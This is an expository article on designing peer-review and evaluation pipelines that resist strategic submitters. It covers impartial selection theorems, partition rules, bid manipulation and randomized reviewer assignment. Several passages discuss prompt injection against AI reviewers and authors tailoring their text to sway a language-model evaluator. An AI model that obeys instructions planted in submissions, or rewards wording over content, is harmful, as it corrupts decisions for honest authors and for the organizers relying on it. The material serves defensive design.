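# Designing AI-assisted evaluation that stays sound when submitters act strategically

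## How an evaluation pipeline works and where submitters can act on it

In peer review, specialists judge work in their own field, usually before a journal publishes it, a conference presents it or a funder funds it. Each reviewer writes comments and gives a score, and an editor or committee uses the reviews to make a decision. An *evaluation pipeline* is the whole process, from submission through choosing reviewers, scoring the work and combining the scores to the final decision. A *submitter* is anyone whose work the pipeline judges. Grant review, hiring and the benchmarks that rank AI models have the same structure, in that someone scores the work and the people who made it care about the score.

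Most of the evidence comes from large computer science conferences, which review full papers and often experiment on their own procedures. Their submissions have also outgrown their supply of reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 papers had 76,159 authors and 17,886 reviewers. Main-track reviewers had four weeks to write their 90,822 reviews, a little over five each. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, grew from 9,467 submissions in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had 18,054 reviewers write 76,139 reviews of its 2026 papers (ICLR, 2026).

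Recruiting more reviewers helps only partly, because newcomers submit papers faster than they become experts. According to ICLR's chairs, about a fifth of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. This shortage of reviewers makes AI appealing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, and its AI system took less than a day to review the 22,977 that passed the initial checks (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

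### One cycle, step by step

**Submission.** Authors upload an abstract and then the paper. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) explains that authors also had to nominate a qualified author of each paper to review other people's papers, and that anyone with four or more submissions had to serve in some role. The overlap between submitters and reviewers is therefore deliberate. AI already checks papers at this stage. ICML authors could send drafts to a Google tool for comments that nobody else saw. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) describes this program as totally separate from review. ICLR ran an automated search for references to papers that do not exist. The search raised many false alarms, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper before ICLR rejected any.

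**Bidding.** Reviewers browse titles and abstracts and *bid* on papers by declaring how willing they are to review each one, typically on a scale from "eager" to "not willing". Xing and Brian (2026) point out in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* that a reviewer gives up nothing by bidding and that the conference cannot check whether a bid reflects the reviewer's real interests. Many papers attract very few positive bids, so a single eager bid can strongly affect who reviews the paper.

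**Affinity scores.** Software estimates how well each reviewer's expertise fits each paper. Older systems compare the words in a reviewer's publications with the words in the submission. Most current systems use document embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. A language model can therefore help determine who reviews a paper even if the conference forbids reviewers to use one.

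**Assignment.** An optimizer then matches papers to people. In Xing and Brian's notation, A(i,j) is reviewer i's affinity for paper j, B(i,j) is the bid, and X(i,j) is 1 if i reviews j and 0 otherwise. The optimizer picks the X that maximizes

Σ w(A(i,j), B(i,j)) · X(i,j)

subject to three constraints: every paper gets k reviewers, no reviewer exceeds a load limit, and nobody reviews a paper with which they have a declared conflict of interest. The weight w rises with both affinity and bid, and in most deployments an eager bid can make up for a sizable shortfall in expertise. Without added randomness the rule is also predictable, which Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, name as one of the things manipulators exploit. People can still correct the result by hand: at ICML, area chairs, the senior researchers who each oversee a batch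 of papers, could replace up to two reviewers per paper without asking anyone.

**Reviews.** ICML's review form asks for written strengths and weaknesses, four ratings from 1 to 4 (soundness, presentation, significance, originality), an overall recommendation from 1 to 6 and the reviewer's confidence. AI can either assist a human reviewer or act as an *AI reviewer*, which reads the submission and returns a review, a score or both. Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML reviewers about their use of AI assistance after a trial of two policies on it. The most common uses were polishing the reviewer's own prose (73.8%) and understanding the paper (66.5%), and 22.5% of those under a total ban admitted using a model anyway. NeurIPS has built a language model into its reviewing interface to assist reviewers in a 2026 experiment. AAAI's system was an AI reviewer, and each paper also received at least two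 human reviews.

**Discussion.** Authors see the reviews and reply, and reviewers may change their scores. ICML limits the exchange to three rounds of 5,000 characters each.

**Aggregation and decision.** The area chair reads everything, writes a summary called a meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs settle the borderline cases. ICML tells area chairs to rely on the content of the reviews and not just the average score, and it bars them from using generative AI in any part of their work, including summarizing. It also collects rankings from authors who submit several papers, and area chairs look more closely where an author's ranking of their own papers diverges widely from the reviewers' scores. In 2026 ICML accepted 6,552 papers, or 26.6%.

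Theorists usually model this last stage as a formula that turns scores or rankings into a list. This is a big simplification because, unlike a formula, an attentive area chair can ignore a suspicious review. But with 24,661 papers, average scores probably influence which papers area chairs focus on, regardless of their instructions.

### Four ways to influence the result

A submitter who also reviews can improve her own paper's chances by marking down a rival. Suppose Ana's paper and a paper she is reviewing compete for the last free place. Ana's paper has scores of 4, 4 and 3, a total of 11. She thinks the rival deserves a 4. Two other people will score the rival, and each is equally likely to give it 3, 4 or 5. The higher total wins, and a tie goes to the rival. If Ana reports a 4, her paper wins only when the other two scores add up to 6, which happens one time in nine. If she reports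 a 2, her paper wins when those scores add up to 8 or less, which happens six times in nine. She doesn't need to know her own paper's scores to do this, because under this rule a lower mark for the rival can never hurt her.

A submitter who also reviews has less to gain from getting a rival's paper rejected when the contest is large. If a conference accepts thousands of papers, one rejection frees one place, which any of a great many borderline papers might take. ICML also discourages area chairs from citing lack of space as a reason to reject. The temptation is stronger when a small panel awards a fixed budget. In *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) cite procedures for awarding National Science Foundation grants and telescope time as open to this kind of manipulation. They also quote Balietti and colleagues, who concluded from a 2016 experiment on peer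 review of art that competition "incentivizes reviewers to behave strategically".

Bids and reviewer profiles affect an earlier step, the assignment of papers to reviewers. A reviewer can bid on a paper to help or sink it. The publication list on a reviewer's profile feeds the affinity score, and a submitter can keep an unwelcome reviewer away by falsely declaring a conflict of interest. NeurIPS acknowledges that a small number of its reviewers have bid deceptively, and it threatens to reject the papers of anyone who invents a conflict. Yet *CABAL* (2026), a simulation study of collusive bidding, observes that most assignment methods treat bids as information about reviewers' preferences rather than as strategic actions.

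A submission's wording and form also influence the person or model evaluating it, and this influence is the *submission channel*. Submitters' use of it ranges from ordinary good writing to prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a paper for a language model to follow. Both ICML and NeurIPS forbid prompt injection, but many practices in between are hard to police, such as adjusting tone and emphasis to whatever a model is known to reward. The submission's text is also used to compute the affinity score, so it can affect the choice of reviewer as well as the review.

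Finally, submitters can make side agreements. A *collusion ring* is a group of reviewers, also submitters, who agree to favor each other's work. Members use their bids and scores to help each other, and some now recruit strangers on public platforms. They need a way to enforce the deal, because a partner who has already received a good review gains nothing by returning the favor. Xing and Brian argue that the discussion stage provides one, because authors always see the reviews of their own paper and can tell whether a partner kept the agreement.

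### What the guarantees promise

A rule is *incentive-compatible* if honest behavior is each participant's best choice under it. The value of this property depends on what the rule's designers assume about the other participants.

The demanding version requires a rule to be *strategyproof*, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Under such a rule, Ana does at least as well by reporting honestly as by lying, whatever she believes about her fellow reviewers.

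A weaker version holds only in equilibrium, meaning that honesty is best *provided the others are honest too*. Suppose a conference pays two reviewers a bonus when their scores for a paper agree. A reviewer whose colleague is honest does best by reading carefully and reporting honestly, as long as a careful reading is the best available guide to the colleague's score. But if the colleague gives every paper a 3, the reviewer earns the bonus by doing the same. Both patterns are stable, and the rule does nothing to select the honest one. Such guarantees are still useful, but somebody has to check whether the other reviewers are in fact honest.

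A rule is *impartial* if a participant's report cannot change whether that participant is selected. Xu and colleagues give an exact version for conferences. Let π be all the rankings that reviewers submit, and let f_j(π) be the final position of paper j. If reviewer i has a conflict of interest with paper j, as an author or otherwise, then f_j(π) = f_j(π′) must hold for any π and π′ that differ only in what i submitted. They call this property strategyproofness rather than impartiality because "impartial" also suggests freedom from bias.

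The terms "strategyproof" and "impartial" are nearly interchangeable when participants care only about their own papers. Suppose a rule is strategyproof, and consider two reports Ana might file. Whichever one is her honest opinion, the other cannot place her paper higher. Both must therefore place it equally, which is what impartiality requires. The two properties differ once Ana cares about somebody else's paper. Xu and colleagues partly address this by protecting every declared conflict, including those with colleagues and advisers. But two strangers who meet in a chat group have no conflict to declare, and an impartial rule leaves them free to inflate each other's scores. The definition of impartiality also covers only changes to one person's report at a time, so it does not rule out joint manipulation by several people.

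Impartiality alone is easy to achieve, since a lottery or any list fixed before the reviews arrive is impartial. Theorists therefore also require some assurance that the outcome reflects what reviewers think, for instance that a paper everyone prefers ranks higher. Partition rules, which split participants into groups so that nobody's report affects their own group's ranking, are the standard way to get some of both.

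### The submission as a move in the game

In all of these definitions, participants choose a *report*, a statement to the pipeline about other people's work, and the papers themselves are treated as fixed. Xu and colleagues' rule f takes rankings as its inputs and does not use the text of the submissions.

If one of the reviewers is a language model, its ranking is a function g(x₁, …, xₙ) of the submitted texts, one of which Ana wrote. Even if the rule is perfectly impartial, so that nothing she says about other papers affects her own paper's position, her choice of words can change the model's ranking and therefore her position. The theorem still holds, because it only restricts what she can gain through her reviews of other papers.

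Human reviewers also read text that authors chose, and authors have always written to please them, so the classical results were never complete protection. But a human reviewer is one of thousands, with private tastes that a submitter can only guess at. AAAI's system read every paper, so any wording that swayed it could have worked across the whole conference. And if a conference builds its AI reviewer on a model that is already public when papers are due, authors can try their drafts on that model first, though without the rest of the conference's system. Submitters have rarely been able to test drafts on something so close to the actual reviewer.

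A designer also cannot fix this by extending impartiality to the text, because a rule under which Ana's paper could not affect its own position would ignore the only thing it is supposed to judge. The evaluator should respond to a paper's content but not to wording that adds nothing to that content. This distinction is much harder to draw than the one between Ana's report and Ana's paper. We therefore need to know which of the guarantees proved for human reviewers still hold when the evaluator is a model that submitters can influence through what they write, and what to add where those guarantees fail.

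## Theorems on selection: rules under which reviewers cannot help their own submissions

Some of the basic theory concerns a simpler case than a conference, in which a group of colleagues must give one of its members a prize and each member nominates one other. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, assume that each member's selfish interest extends only to whether she wins, and that she also has a disinterested opinion about who else deserves the prize. An impartial rule uses those opinions without letting any member's nomination affect whether she wins.

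Giving the prize to whoever has the most nominations fails this test. Suppose Ana has received three nominations, Ben has received two, and Ana thinks Ben deserves the prize. If she nominates him, they tie, and Ben might win the tie-break. If she nominates somebody with no support, she wins outright.

Under an impartial rule, Ana does equally well whichever nomination she makes. She has no reason to lie, but she also has no reason to be honest or think hard. A reviewer who scores at random loses nothing. Getting careful reports requires some further incentive, such as peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their reports relate to other people's.

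Holzman and Moulin's main construction splits the group into districts of at least three people. A person becomes a local winner if more than half of her district nominates her. Everyone else's original nominations then decide which local winner gets the prize. People cannot nominate themselves, so they cannot make themselves local winners, and a local winner's own nomination does not count in the final choice. If no district produces a local winner, the prize goes to a default person named in advance, whose own nomination does not count towards choosing local winners.

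The default person can therefore win without a single nomination. Holzman and Moulin prove that every impartial rule either can give the prize to a person whom nobody nominates or can deny it to a person whom all the others nominate. They also prove that an impartial rule that only counts nominations, without regard to who made them, must give the prize to the same person every time, so a useful impartial rule has to take into account who nominated whom. If Ana's ballot cannot affect whether Ana wins, and the rule treats her ballot like everyone else's, then her ballot cannot affect whether anyone else wins either.

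### Two pairs and two places

Splitting people into groups works for reviews as well. Take four authors who review each other's papers for two places. The organizer puts Ana and Ben in one pair and Carla and Dev in the other, has each pair score the other pair's papers from 1 to 6, and accepts the better paper from each pair. Their honest scores are:

| Paper by | Scores received | Total |
|---|---|---|
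| Carla | 5 from Ana, 4 from Ben | 9 |
| Ben | 3 from Carla, 5 from Dev | 8 |
| Ana | 4 from Carla, 3 from Dev | 7 |
| Dev | 2 from Ana, 4 from Ben | 6 |

If the organizer accepted the two highest totals, Ana could get in by lowering the score she gives Carla from 5 to 1. Carla's total would fall to 5 and Ana would move up to second. Under the pair rule, the same lie would give Carla's place to Dev but wouldn't help Ana. She is competing only with Ben, whom she does not score, so she loses to him by 7 to 8 whatever scores she gives Carla and Dev. Ana could still beat Ben through a deal across the pairs, in which she and Carla agree to give each other a 6.

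The rule still accepts the two best papers here because they are in different pairs. Now suppose each paper would get the same total however the organizer drew the pairs. One of the three possible pairings puts Carla with Ben, and the organizer then has to reject Ben's 8 and accept Ana's 7. That loss is small, but if Ana's and Dev's papers were worthless, the program would lose half its value. A random draw produces this pairing one time in three, so even in that extreme case the rule keeps five sixths of the value on average. If the pairs were fixed in advance and Carla was with Ben, the organizer would lose half for certain.

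### Why rules without randomness can fail completely

Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) asked in *Sum of Us* how much an impartial rule must lose in general. In their model, each of n people approves of any number of the others, or of nobody, and the rule selects exactly k people. They compare the selected people's total approvals with those of the k most approved people. Their main negative result is that, for any k smaller than n, every impartial rule that uses no randomness will in some cases select only people with no approvals, although somebody else has some. Such a rule therefore cannot guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the best possible total.

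An example with two people and one place shows why. Ana and Ben approve of each other, and the rule, which has to pick one of them, picks Ana. Ben then withdraws his approval. Under impartiality, this cannot change whether Ben is selected, so Ana still wins, although she now has no approvals and Ben has one.

The problem remains even when nearly everyone gets a place. Suppose there are three people and two places, and let Carla be the person the rule leaves out when nobody approves of anybody. Ana and Ben can each approve of Carla or abstain, which gives four cases. In three of them, Carla has at least one approval and the others have none, so a rule with any guarantee must select her. The rule fills eight places across the four cases. Carla takes three, so Ana and Ben share the other five. Ana's own vote cannot affect her selection, so for each choice Ben makes, she gets a place either in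 both of the resulting cases or in neither. Her count is therefore even, and so is Ben's by the same argument, which is impossible because two even numbers cannot add up to five. The same argument works for every larger group with fewer places than people.

These are extreme cases, in which almost nobody approves of anybody. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2019), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees*, therefore measure the loss as a difference in votes instead of a ratio. If n people make one nomination each, the paper's randomized rule picks a winner whose expected shortfall from the top vote count grows only in proportion to √n. This shortfall is small when a sizable share of a large group supports the favorite.

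The impossibility also depends on requiring an exact number of winners. Alon and colleagues describe a rule without randomness that selects one or two people and always includes someone with an approval, if anyone has one. In their survey, Olckers and Walsh call flexibility in the number of prizes crucial. Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, show that a little flexibility can be enough. In their rule, the person with the most nominations wins, and a runner-up who trails by one vote also wins if she nominated the leader. She could have tied for first place by nominating somebody without support instead, so letting her win removes her incentive to do that.

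Conferences have an advantage over grant panels here because they can accept a few papers more or fewer. The known guarantees for rules that don't use randomness are still weak. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (Cembrano, Griesbach and Stahlberg, 2023) gives the first such guarantee for numerical scores. Its rule enters each person in two contests, against different rivals each time, and selects at most k people. It secures roughly k/(2n) of the best possible total score, where n is the number of candidates. For a contest the size of ICML 2026, with 6,552 places for 24,661 papers, the formula gives one eighth, assuming one paper per reviewer. Typical results should be much better than this worst case, but the guarantee is too weak to justify recommending the rule.

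### What randomness recovers

Alon and colleagues address this by drawing the groups at random. In the simplest version, a coin toss assigns each person to one of two groups, and the rule selects the k/2 people in each group with the most approvals from the other group. On average, the winners have at least a quarter of the best possible number of approvals. An approval counts only if the voter and the candidate land in different groups, which happens half the time. The total can be halved again because the best candidates may end up in the same group, which has only half the places.

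The loss shrinks when there are many places. With about k^(1/3) groups instead of two, the expected shortfall becomes a negligible share of the total as k grows. If ICML had divided its 2026 submissions into random halves and taken the best 3,276 from each, on average only about 28 of the 6,552 best papers would have lost their places to slightly weaker ones. This assumes that the split does not make the reviews worse, but worse reviews turn out to be the main drawback of splitting.

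*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) improves the guarantee for a single prize from a quarter to one half, which is the best possible. In the earlier example, where Ana and Ben approve of each other, at least one of them, say Ben, wins with probability at most one half. If Ben withdraws his approval of Ana, his chance stays the same, but he is now the only person with an approval. The rule therefore picks the right winner at most half the time in that case.

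The permutation mechanism puts everyone in random order and goes down the list, keeping a provisional leader. It compares each newcomer with the leader by counting approvals from people it has already examined, excluding those the leader gave. A newcomer who does at least as well takes the lead. The rule is impartial because a person's approvals count only after she can no longer win.

*A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a short proof that this achieves one half. Suppose the most popular person has Δ supporters, and j of them come before her in the order. When her turn comes, either she takes the lead with at least j approvals that count, or the current leader already has at least j. The leader's count never falls, so the final winner also has at least j. Every value of j from 0 to Δ is equally likely, so the winner has at least Δ/2 approvals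 on average.

Bousquet and colleagues also show that the bound of one half is too low for elections with many votes. Once the favorite has enough supporters, the permutation mechanism keeps about three quarters of her support. Another of their rules keeps nearly all of it by first estimating everyone else's popularity from a random sample of voters.

None of these results extends to collusion. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule that resists even coalitions of two can do hardly better than picking winners at random.

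### Letting the places follow the scores

Random partition gives each group the same number of places, give or take one, whatever the quality of its papers. Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2019), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, let the reviews decide how many places each group gets. Their rule, Exact Dollar Partition, works like this:

1. Divide the n participants into groups, or clusters, of nearly equal size.
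2. Have each participant score m others, all outside her own cluster.
3. Rescale her scores so that they add up to one. She has, in effect, one dollar to divide among the people she reviewed.
4. Add up the dollars each cluster receives, divide by n, and multiply by the number of places. This is the cluster's quota.
5. Round each quota up or down by a lottery that keeps every cluster's expected number of places equal to its exact quota.
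6. Fill each cluster's places with its highest scorers.

Aziz and colleagues work through an example with eight people in four clusters of two, competing for five places. One reviewer gives scores of 56 and 98 out of 100, which become 0.36 and 0.64 of a dollar. The clusters' quotas are 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55. Each cluster is guaranteed one place, and the last cluster has about a 55% chance of getting the fifth place.

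Ana always gives away exactly one dollar, all of it to other clusters, so she cannot change her own cluster's quota or her rank within the cluster. She can shift the odds between other clusters, but she gains nothing by doing so. In simulations by Aziz and colleagues, the rule selected high-quality candidates more often and more consistently than the other strategyproof rules they tested.

With only two clusters, the quotas don't reflect quality, because every reviewer's whole dollar has to go to the other cluster. Rescaling also removes information about the overall quality of the work. A reviewer who reads two equally excellent proposals gives each 50 cents, and so does a reviewer who reads two equally poor ones. A strong cluster therefore gets extra places only when reviewers compare its members directly with members of other clusters.

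### Papers with several authors

All these rules assume that each person has one submission and each submission has one author. But at a conference, Ana may have written one paper with Ben, and Ben another with Carla. Xu and colleagues describe this with an authorship graph, which has reviewers on one side, papers on the other, and a line from each reviewer to every paper she wrote. Lines can also mark other conflicts of interest. Ana, Ben and Carla belong to one connected piece of this graph. A partition has to keep each connected piece whole, because otherwise Ben would be reviewing papers that compete with one of his own.

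A rule should also respect reviewers' opinions, so Xu and colleagues require *group unanimity*. Suppose the papers fall into two sets, and every reviewer who read papers from both prefers all those she read from the first set to all those she read from the second. The final ranking must then put a paper from the first set above a paper from the second whenever at least one reviewer has read both.

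A stronger requirement, that one paper rank above another whenever everyone who read both prefers it, is usually impossible to meet even with perfectly honest reviewers. Suppose Ana reads papers 1 and 2 and prefers 1, Ben reads 2 and 3 and prefers 2, and Carla reads 3 and 1 and prefers 3. Each pair of papers has one reader, so each preference is unanimous, and the ranking would have to put 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, which is impossible.

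For some authorship graphs, a strategyproof rule cannot satisfy even group unanimity. In the extreme case where every reviewer has a conflict with every paper, no review may affect any paper's position, so the ranking has to ignore the reviews. Xu and colleagues also suspect that group unanimity and strategyproofness are incompatible whenever the reviews link all the papers, as they do at most conferences. They have proved this only for one small arrangement of three reviewers.

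Their own algorithm, Divide-and-Rank, finds the connected pieces of the authorship graph and sorts them into two sides, C and D, of roughly equal size. Reviewers on side C review only papers from side D, and vice versa. Any standard method can assign reviewers within that restriction. The algorithm then ranks each side's papers separately and merges the two lists in a pattern that depends only on their lengths, alternating if the lengths are equal. Ana's reviews therefore affect only the order of papers on the other side.

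The method works if each side has enough reviewers for the other side's papers. If nobody reviews more than μ papers and every paper needs λ reviews, the condition is

|papers in C| / |reviewers in D| ≤ μ/λ,

and the same with C and D exchanged. Xu and colleagues prove that Divide-and-Rank is then both strategyproof and group unanimous.

Merging the two sides by a fixed pattern is fair only if they are about equally good. Xu and colleagues show that papers in a large conference are unlikely to end up far from their proper positions, but they assume that quality is unrelated to who writes with whom. This assumption seems doubtful. If several strong laboratories collaborate, their papers will be on the same side, competing with each other for half of the places. Exact Dollar Partition could correct for this, but it needs three or more groups, so the authorship graph must be easier to split.

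### The cost at ICLR

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on the submissions to ICLR 2017 and 2018. They did not know who had reviewed, so they treated every author as a reviewer. In 2017, the 489 papers and their 1,417 authors formed 253 connected groups. The largest group had 371 authors and 133 papers, or 27% of all papers, and the next largest had only 20 papers. It was easy to divide the groups into two similar halves.

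They then measured how much the partition worsened the match between reviewers and papers. For the 911 papers of 2018, they calculated affinity scores from the text of each paper and of each reviewer's publications, then assigned three reviewers to each paper and at most six papers to each reviewer. The average affinity of the assigned pairs was 0.0880 without the partition and 0.0782 with it, a drop of about 11%. A random split that ignored authorship gave 0.0779, so nearly all of the loss comes from having half as many reviewers to choose from rather than from keeping co-authors together. Nobody has shown how an 11% drop in affinity affects the reviews, since the score is only a rough guide to expertise.

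### Does co-authorship still leave room for a partition?

These counts stop in 2018, and ICML 2026 received 27 times as many papers as ICLR 2018. The largest connected piece had already grown from 27% to 30% of the papers between 2017 and 2018. A partition becomes impossible well before that piece contains every paper. ICML had 17,886 reviewers for its 24,661 papers. If each reviewer could review six papers, each paper needed three reviews, and the largest piece contained the same share of the reviewers as of the papers, Xu and colleagues' condition would fail once that share passed 59%. With four reviews per paper, the limit would be 52%.

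Some features of current conferences make a partition easier than these figures suggest. Only authors who also review can link papers, and ICML had more than four times as many authors as reviewers. Papers with no author on the reviewing committee, about a fifth of those at ICLR 2026, can go on either side. But the reviewers are probably also the authors who write many papers, and those authors create most of the links.

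Conferences could also excuse some of those people from reviewing. When Xu and colleagues removed the 50 most prolific authors, 3.5% of the total, from the ICLR 2017 reviewer pool, the largest piece shrank from 133 papers to 18. This would be awkward today because ICML requires prolific authors to review.

A large conference may therefore still be able to find a partition that covers only authors' conflicts with their own papers, perhaps by excusing some reviewers. Covering conflicts between colleagues as well is very probably impossible, because those conflicts link all the papers from one university or company, and papers with authors at two institutions then link the institutions to each other. Any conference could check this from its own records, since a computer can quickly find the connected pieces of a graph.

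### Adding a model to the proof

Xu and colleagues had human reviewers in mind, so applying their theorem to language models is an inference. Their proof requires that no reviewer scores papers on her own side and that the order of those papers depends only on reviews from the other side. The proof holds those reviews fixed while she varies her own.

Suppose Ana drafts her reviews with a language model. The theorem still holds, because it covers any report she might submit, including a lazy, false or machine-written one. This is reassuring, since even a total ban does not stop every reviewer from using a model. But the theorem only guarantees that Ana's reviews cannot help her own submissions. The reviews may still be bad, and if she lets the model judge the papers, their authors can influence her reviews by writing for the model.

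An AI reviewer that has no paper of its own fits into the theorem even more easily. It has no lines in the authorship graph, so it can review papers on both sides of the partition. A conference could also excuse its most prolific authors from reviewing, or cope with one huge connected piece of the graph, by having a model review the papers that too few people on the other side can take. If models wrote all the reviews, no submitter could help herself by reviewing, because she wouldn't review. But the model's report still depends on the text of the submission, so the conference would be preventing influence through reviewing by relying more heavily on an evaluator that submitters can influence through the submission channel.

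The partition fails if a model reads several submissions in one context, for instance to rank a batch of ten. Suppose Ana's and Ben's papers are on the same side and compete for the same places. If both are in the batch, the wording of Ana's paper may lower Ben's score as well as raise her own. The theorem still strictly holds, but the partition no longer serves its purpose of keeping Ana from influencing her rivals' scores.

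The problem is worse if the model is also given the human reviews, say to summarize them or to calibrate its own scores. Ana's review of Carla's paper can then change the model's review of Ana's or Ben's paper. The proof assumes that the other reviews stay fixed when Ana changes hers, so the theorem no longer applies.

The simplest defense is to give the model one submission at a time, in a fresh context, with no reviews of other papers. If the model needs several papers for comparison, a conference with two sides could show it at most one from each. Ana's wording might then affect the score of a paper on the other side, but that paper is not competing with hers. This works only because the number of places on each side is fixed in advance. Under Exact Dollar Partition, the scores also determine how many places each cluster gets, so lowering the score of a paper in another cluster could gain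 her own cluster an extra place.

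## Theorems on assignment: limiting the chance of getting a chosen reviewer

A partition stops Ana's reviews from helping her own paper, but she can still use them to help a friend or sink a paper she dislikes. She can do either only if she is assigned the paper, and an assignment rule can make that unlikely without any information about her motive.

The usual assignment step maximizes the total matching score of the assigned reviewer–paper pairs. The score S(i,j) combines reviewer i's affinity for paper j with the reviewer's bid on it. Each reviewer gets at most μ papers, each paper gets λ reviews, and no one reviews a paper with which they have a conflict of interest. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly even with millions of pairs.

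### What a bid is worth

Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, explain how AAAI built bids into its scores in 2021. The organizers computed an expertise score from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 meant a match that would do in a pinch and 0.75 a good one. They then raised that score to a power that depended on the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". This gives:

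| Expertise score | Not willing | No bid | Willing | Eager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | under 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | under 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A passable reviewer who bids eagerly ranks above a good one who doesn't bid. Leyton-Brown and colleagues chose the exponents applied to reviewers' scores so that nobody could use bids to get a paper they were plainly unqualified to review, and a score of zero stays at zero. But an eager reviewer with a score of 0.1 still ranks above a passable one who made no bid. The eager reviewer would often not get the paper anyway, because the median paper had 43 qualified reviewers who had bid for it.

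Bids decide a large share of assignments. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment*, quote figures from AAAI 2021 showing that 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid positively, and that an estimated 79.3% of those might not have happened without the bid. About three in five assignments may therefore have depended on a bid. Since reviewers give up nothing by bidding and no one can check whether their bids are honest, a dishonest reviewer has a strong incentive to misuse them.

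In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020), Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues simulated one reviewer bidding strategically to get one paper. They used text affinities from ICLR 2018 and artificial bids modeled on those at an earlier NeurIPS. The reviewer with the eighth-highest affinity for a paper never got it without bidding and always got it with strategic bids. With strategic bids, the reviewer with the hundredth-highest affinity had a better than one in four chance of getting it.

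Some venues, including the computer vision conference CVPR, have responded by abolishing bids. But bids reveal interests that a publication list misses, and they let reviewers correct bad affinity scores. In *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) propose keeping bids but assigning papers by predicted bids instead. Their system predicts each bid from everyone's bids and from features such as text affinity, so an out-of-character bid has little effect. Honest bids also lose influence, however. When Jecmen and colleagues tested the system for their 2022 comparison, most of the 1,000 reviewers they sampled would have received the same papers whether or not they bid. The system also depends on dishonest reviewers being unable to change the features it uses.

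### A lottery with a cap

The 2020 paper by Jecmen and colleagues takes a different approach. It lets people bid as they like, but limits to q the probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper. Instead of choosing an assignment directly, the program first chooses a table of probabilities F(i,j):

maximize Σ S(i,j) · F(i,j)

subject to

- Σ_j F(i,j) ≤ μ for every reviewer i,
- Σ_i F(i,j) = λ for every paper j,
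- 0 ≤ F(i,j) ≤ q for every pair, with F(i,j) = 0 where there is a conflict of interest.

Suppose Ana and Ben must each review one of two papers, one by Carla and one by Dev. Ana scores 0.9 for Carla's paper and 0.5 for Dev's. Ben scores 0.6 for Carla's and 0.8 for Dev's. The best assignment gives Carla's paper to Ana and Dev's to Ben, for a total of 1.7. The reverse totals 1.1. If the probability of each pairing is capped at 0.7, the program gives the best assignment a probability of 0.7 and the reverse 0.3. The expected total is 1.52, or 89% of the maximum.

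The conference then has to draw an assignment with these probabilities. It can't draw each pair separately, because Ana and Ben might both get Carla's paper and nobody Dev's. Instead, the algorithm finds a loop of undecided pairs, here Ana–Carla–Ben–Dev and back to Ana. It can shift the probabilities in either of two directions, raising every second one in the loop and lowering the others by the same amount until one reaches 0 or 1. In the example, a shift of 0.3 in one direction produces the better assignment, and a shift of 0.7 in the other produces the reverse. Choosing the first direction with probability 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7) keeps every pair's overall chance exactly where the program set it. In a real conference, each shift settles at least one pair, and the algorithm repeats the step until all are settled. A theorem from economics guarantees that any table of probabilities that respects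 the load limits can be turned into a lottery this way.

Jecmen and colleagues' whole procedure took an average of 41 seconds to run on the ICLR 2018 data, with 2,435 reviewers and the same workloads as in Xu and colleagues' partition test. With a cap of 0.5, the lottery kept 90.8% of the best possible total affinity. The 9.2% loss is similar to the 11% lost with the partition. Each paper needs three reviews, and a cap of 0.5 means drawing them from at least six candidates, so some of the work goes to the fourth, fifth and sixth best reviewers. A cap of 0.1 would require at least 30 candidates per paper, which was impossible for another dataset in the study that had only 24 reviewers.

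In the bidding simulation, the cap kept the manipulator's chance of success at or below 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. For reviewers with very low affinity, the cap sometimes raised that chance slightly, because the lottery draws from more people for each paper.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues object that randomization can greatly reduce match quality. AAAI 2021 chose instead to discard suspicious bids, on the grounds that most papers had plenty of other qualified reviewers. But when a paper has many qualified reviewers, a lottery also reduces match quality less, since the sixth-best reviewer is nearly as good as the third. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, report that several conferences have used capped lotteries with very little loss of match quality. The loss is probably greatest in small specialties,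 where few people can review a paper and reviewers are also most likely to know its authors.

Organizers can also set a different cap on the assignment probability for each reviewer-paper pair. If they think there is a 20% chance that a reviewer would treat a certain paper dishonestly, and want the chance of a dishonest assignment to be at most 5%, they can cap that pair's probability at 25%.

### Several accomplices

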